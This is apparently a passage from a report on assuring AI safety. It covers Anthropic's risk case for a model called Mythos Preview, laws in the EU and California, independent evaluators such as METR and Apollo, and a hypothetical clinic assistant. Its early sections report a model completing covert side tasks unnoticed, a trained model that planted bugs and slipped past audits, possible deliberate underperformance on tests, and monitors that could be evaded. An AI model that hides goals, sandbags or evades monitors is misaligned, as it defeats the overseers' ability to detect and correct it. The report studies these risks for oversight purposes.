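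| The model could not reliably hide such goals | With long written reasoning, it completed a secret side task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time | Researchers doubt that it could fake such plausible results |
| The model showed no such goals | Automated audits and invented scenarios | Monitoring of real work by Anthropic's staff |
| Anthropic would catch most harmful actions | Monitors caught most planted misbehaviour; a METR employee spent three weeks attacking them | Staff review the model's work; the model seems not to know the monitors' weaknesses |

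Anthropic reasons that if the audits found no dangerous tendency, then the model has none, it hid one, or the audits never created a situation that would reveal it. The company thinks hiding is unlikely because the model is bad at keeping secrets. To help rule out the third possibility, it relies mainly on its staff's real use of the model, which has the advantage of not being a test that the model could recognise.

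Anthropic's tests of its own methods are among the most informative evidence. In four exercises, the company trained models to misbehave and checked whether its audits would detect it. The audits succeeded in the earlier exercises but missed the most recent model, which put bugs into code only after people had used it several times with the same memory file. Monitoring of everyday use did catch that model.

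Anthropic acknowledges that evidence from earlier models is weaker for Mythos Preview than it was for previous releases, because Mythos Preview is a larger jump in ability. The company also found that a technical error gave the software that scores the model access to its private reasoning in about 8% of one kind of training episode. This may have taught the model to control what it writes in that reasoning, which would make the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

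The two main parts of the argument are also not fully independent, because both assume that the model is bad at acting covertly. A model that was good at it might get past both the audits and the monitors. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model deliberately did badly on the tests of this ability, but can't rule it out. If it did, both parts of the argument would be weaker.

Anthropic rates each factor that reduces the risk as weak or moderate and gives no probability for the overall risk, so a reader can't compare "very low" with 1/L. The company says the assessment won't automatically apply to similar later models, and that it will probably repeat the analysis for any new training run that could change the result.

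### What the law requires

Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have special duties, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). They must evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The list does not include getting a regulator's approval before release.

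A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified outsiders assess their models, unless they have already shown a model to be comparably safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time.

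California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since 1 January 2026 and relies on disclosure. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

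The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But it doesn't require a model to meet a pass mark or get the state's approval before release. A version the California State Assembly considered in 2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the result as a foundational but limited regime.

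American law on medical devices comes much closer to what this report means by authorisation. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of a high-risk device generally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. The maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and the agency weighs the probable health benefits against the probable risks. The agency can also approve a plan for future changes, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each change it covers.

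### Claims that tests of behaviour can't establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that the new AI rules call for assurances that behavioural evidence can't provide. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and compared the access needed to check each one's claims with the access independent testers have. They call the difference the audit gap. It is widest for claims of absence, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same results as a model without one.

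They concede that tests often provide enough evidence for narrower claims, such as whether a system has a given ability, is biased against a group or copes with specified disturbances. Most of what a clinic needs to know about an assistant for patients falls into this category. They also explain that aviation and medical devices are easier to regulate because engineers better understand how these products fail, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions the products face.

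Seth and Sankarapu seem to read the law too strongly in places. Under SB 53, a developer has to assess the risk that a model evades human control and publish a summary, but it can comply without proving that the model has no hidden objectives. They do distinguish complying with a law from giving outsiders a way to verify the claim, but regulators and the public may mistake a compliant report for proof of something it never established.

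### What evidence from inside a model can add

The most practical internal method at present is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a pattern in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, most alarms can be false. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe run on 10,000 answers will flag nearly all of the ten or so deceptive ones, but also about 100 honest ones. The probe is therefore useful for choosing which answers to investigate. The absence of an alarm is good evidence against deception only if any deception in the real model resembles the examples the probe was trained on.

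Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers combine three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe for the behaviour in question
- "activation patching", in which researchers change part of the model's internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training

Under the proposal, an outside tester would reproduce the results in a sealed computing environment to keep the weights secret. According to the proposal, probes and some patching are feasible today for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of methods is not yet feasible for the largest models. A serious objection is that a probe can give consistent results without measuring what causes the behaviour. Agreement among three different methods makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

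For now, evidence from a model's internals works best as a check on other tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This made the earlier test results somewhat more credible, though Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that behaves well only in tests.

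### Who does the testing

Developers know their systems best but also have the most to gain from a favourable result. Srivastava grades evidence by how independent its producer is, from the team that built the system up to an outsider with no commercial stake. Independent evidence can still be wrong, and an outsider with poor access may learn less than the developer's own staff.

In October 2026 Anthropic tried to provide both independence and access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that it may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.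 UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest of three levels, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers therefore can't infer much from the absence of a bad report from these evaluators.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These questions resemble the steps of Anthropic's argument for Mythos Preview, but an outsider will examine them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove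 confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

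Time matters as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

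Outside assessments can also take place before a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, which suits dangers that arise while a company is using a model only internally. However, the developers decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

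### A limited permission for the patient assistant

A clinic can't send a team into an AI company, but it can use published assessments and test its own configuration. This table shows hypothetical results for a clinic's assistant.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open | Condition on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 new, independent emergency cases in English, with no misses | It misses at most about 1 in 1,000 emergencies described this fully | Other languages; patients who leave out symptoms | English only; emergency advice always on screen |
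| Randomised trial of 2,000 adults: 60% choose the right action with the assistant, 45% with their usual sources | It helps adults like these decide what to do | Children; serious harms rarer than about 1 in 300 | Adults only; staff watch for rare harms |
| Two separate red teams fail to obtain another patient's records | Similar attackers would probably fail too | More skilled attackers; faults that both teams missed | No access to records |
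| 20,000 replayed messages from the clinic's own patients, with errors about as common as in the tests | It behaves similarly on ordinary messages | Long conversations; new kinds of request | A nurse takes over after ten messages |
| First 500 patients, with nurses checking every reply and finding no serious error; they caught 18 of 20 planted errors | Serious errors affect fewer than about 0.7% of patients, if nurses catch 90% | Later updates; how patients fare without the checks | Nurses check a random 10% each week; a new model needs new tests |

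The clinic could reasonably let English-speaking adults use this version of the assistant for six months to decide whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The clinic should suspend the assistant if it misses an emergency, and review the permission at the end of the six months. Some conditions make up for what the tests can't show. For example, red-teaming can't prove that the assistant would never leak records, but denying it access to records prevents it from leaking them.

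Waiting for better evidence would delay the benefit to patients. If 1,000 patients a month use the assistant and the trial result holds, about 150 more of them will choose the right action each month. If the clinic delayed the assistant for everyone for six months while it tested a Portuguese version, English speakers would make about 900 fewer good decisions, and Portuguese speakers would gain nothing because they have to wait for that test either way. The clinic should therefore start with English and set a date for the Portuguese test, so that Portuguese speakers aren't excluded permanently.
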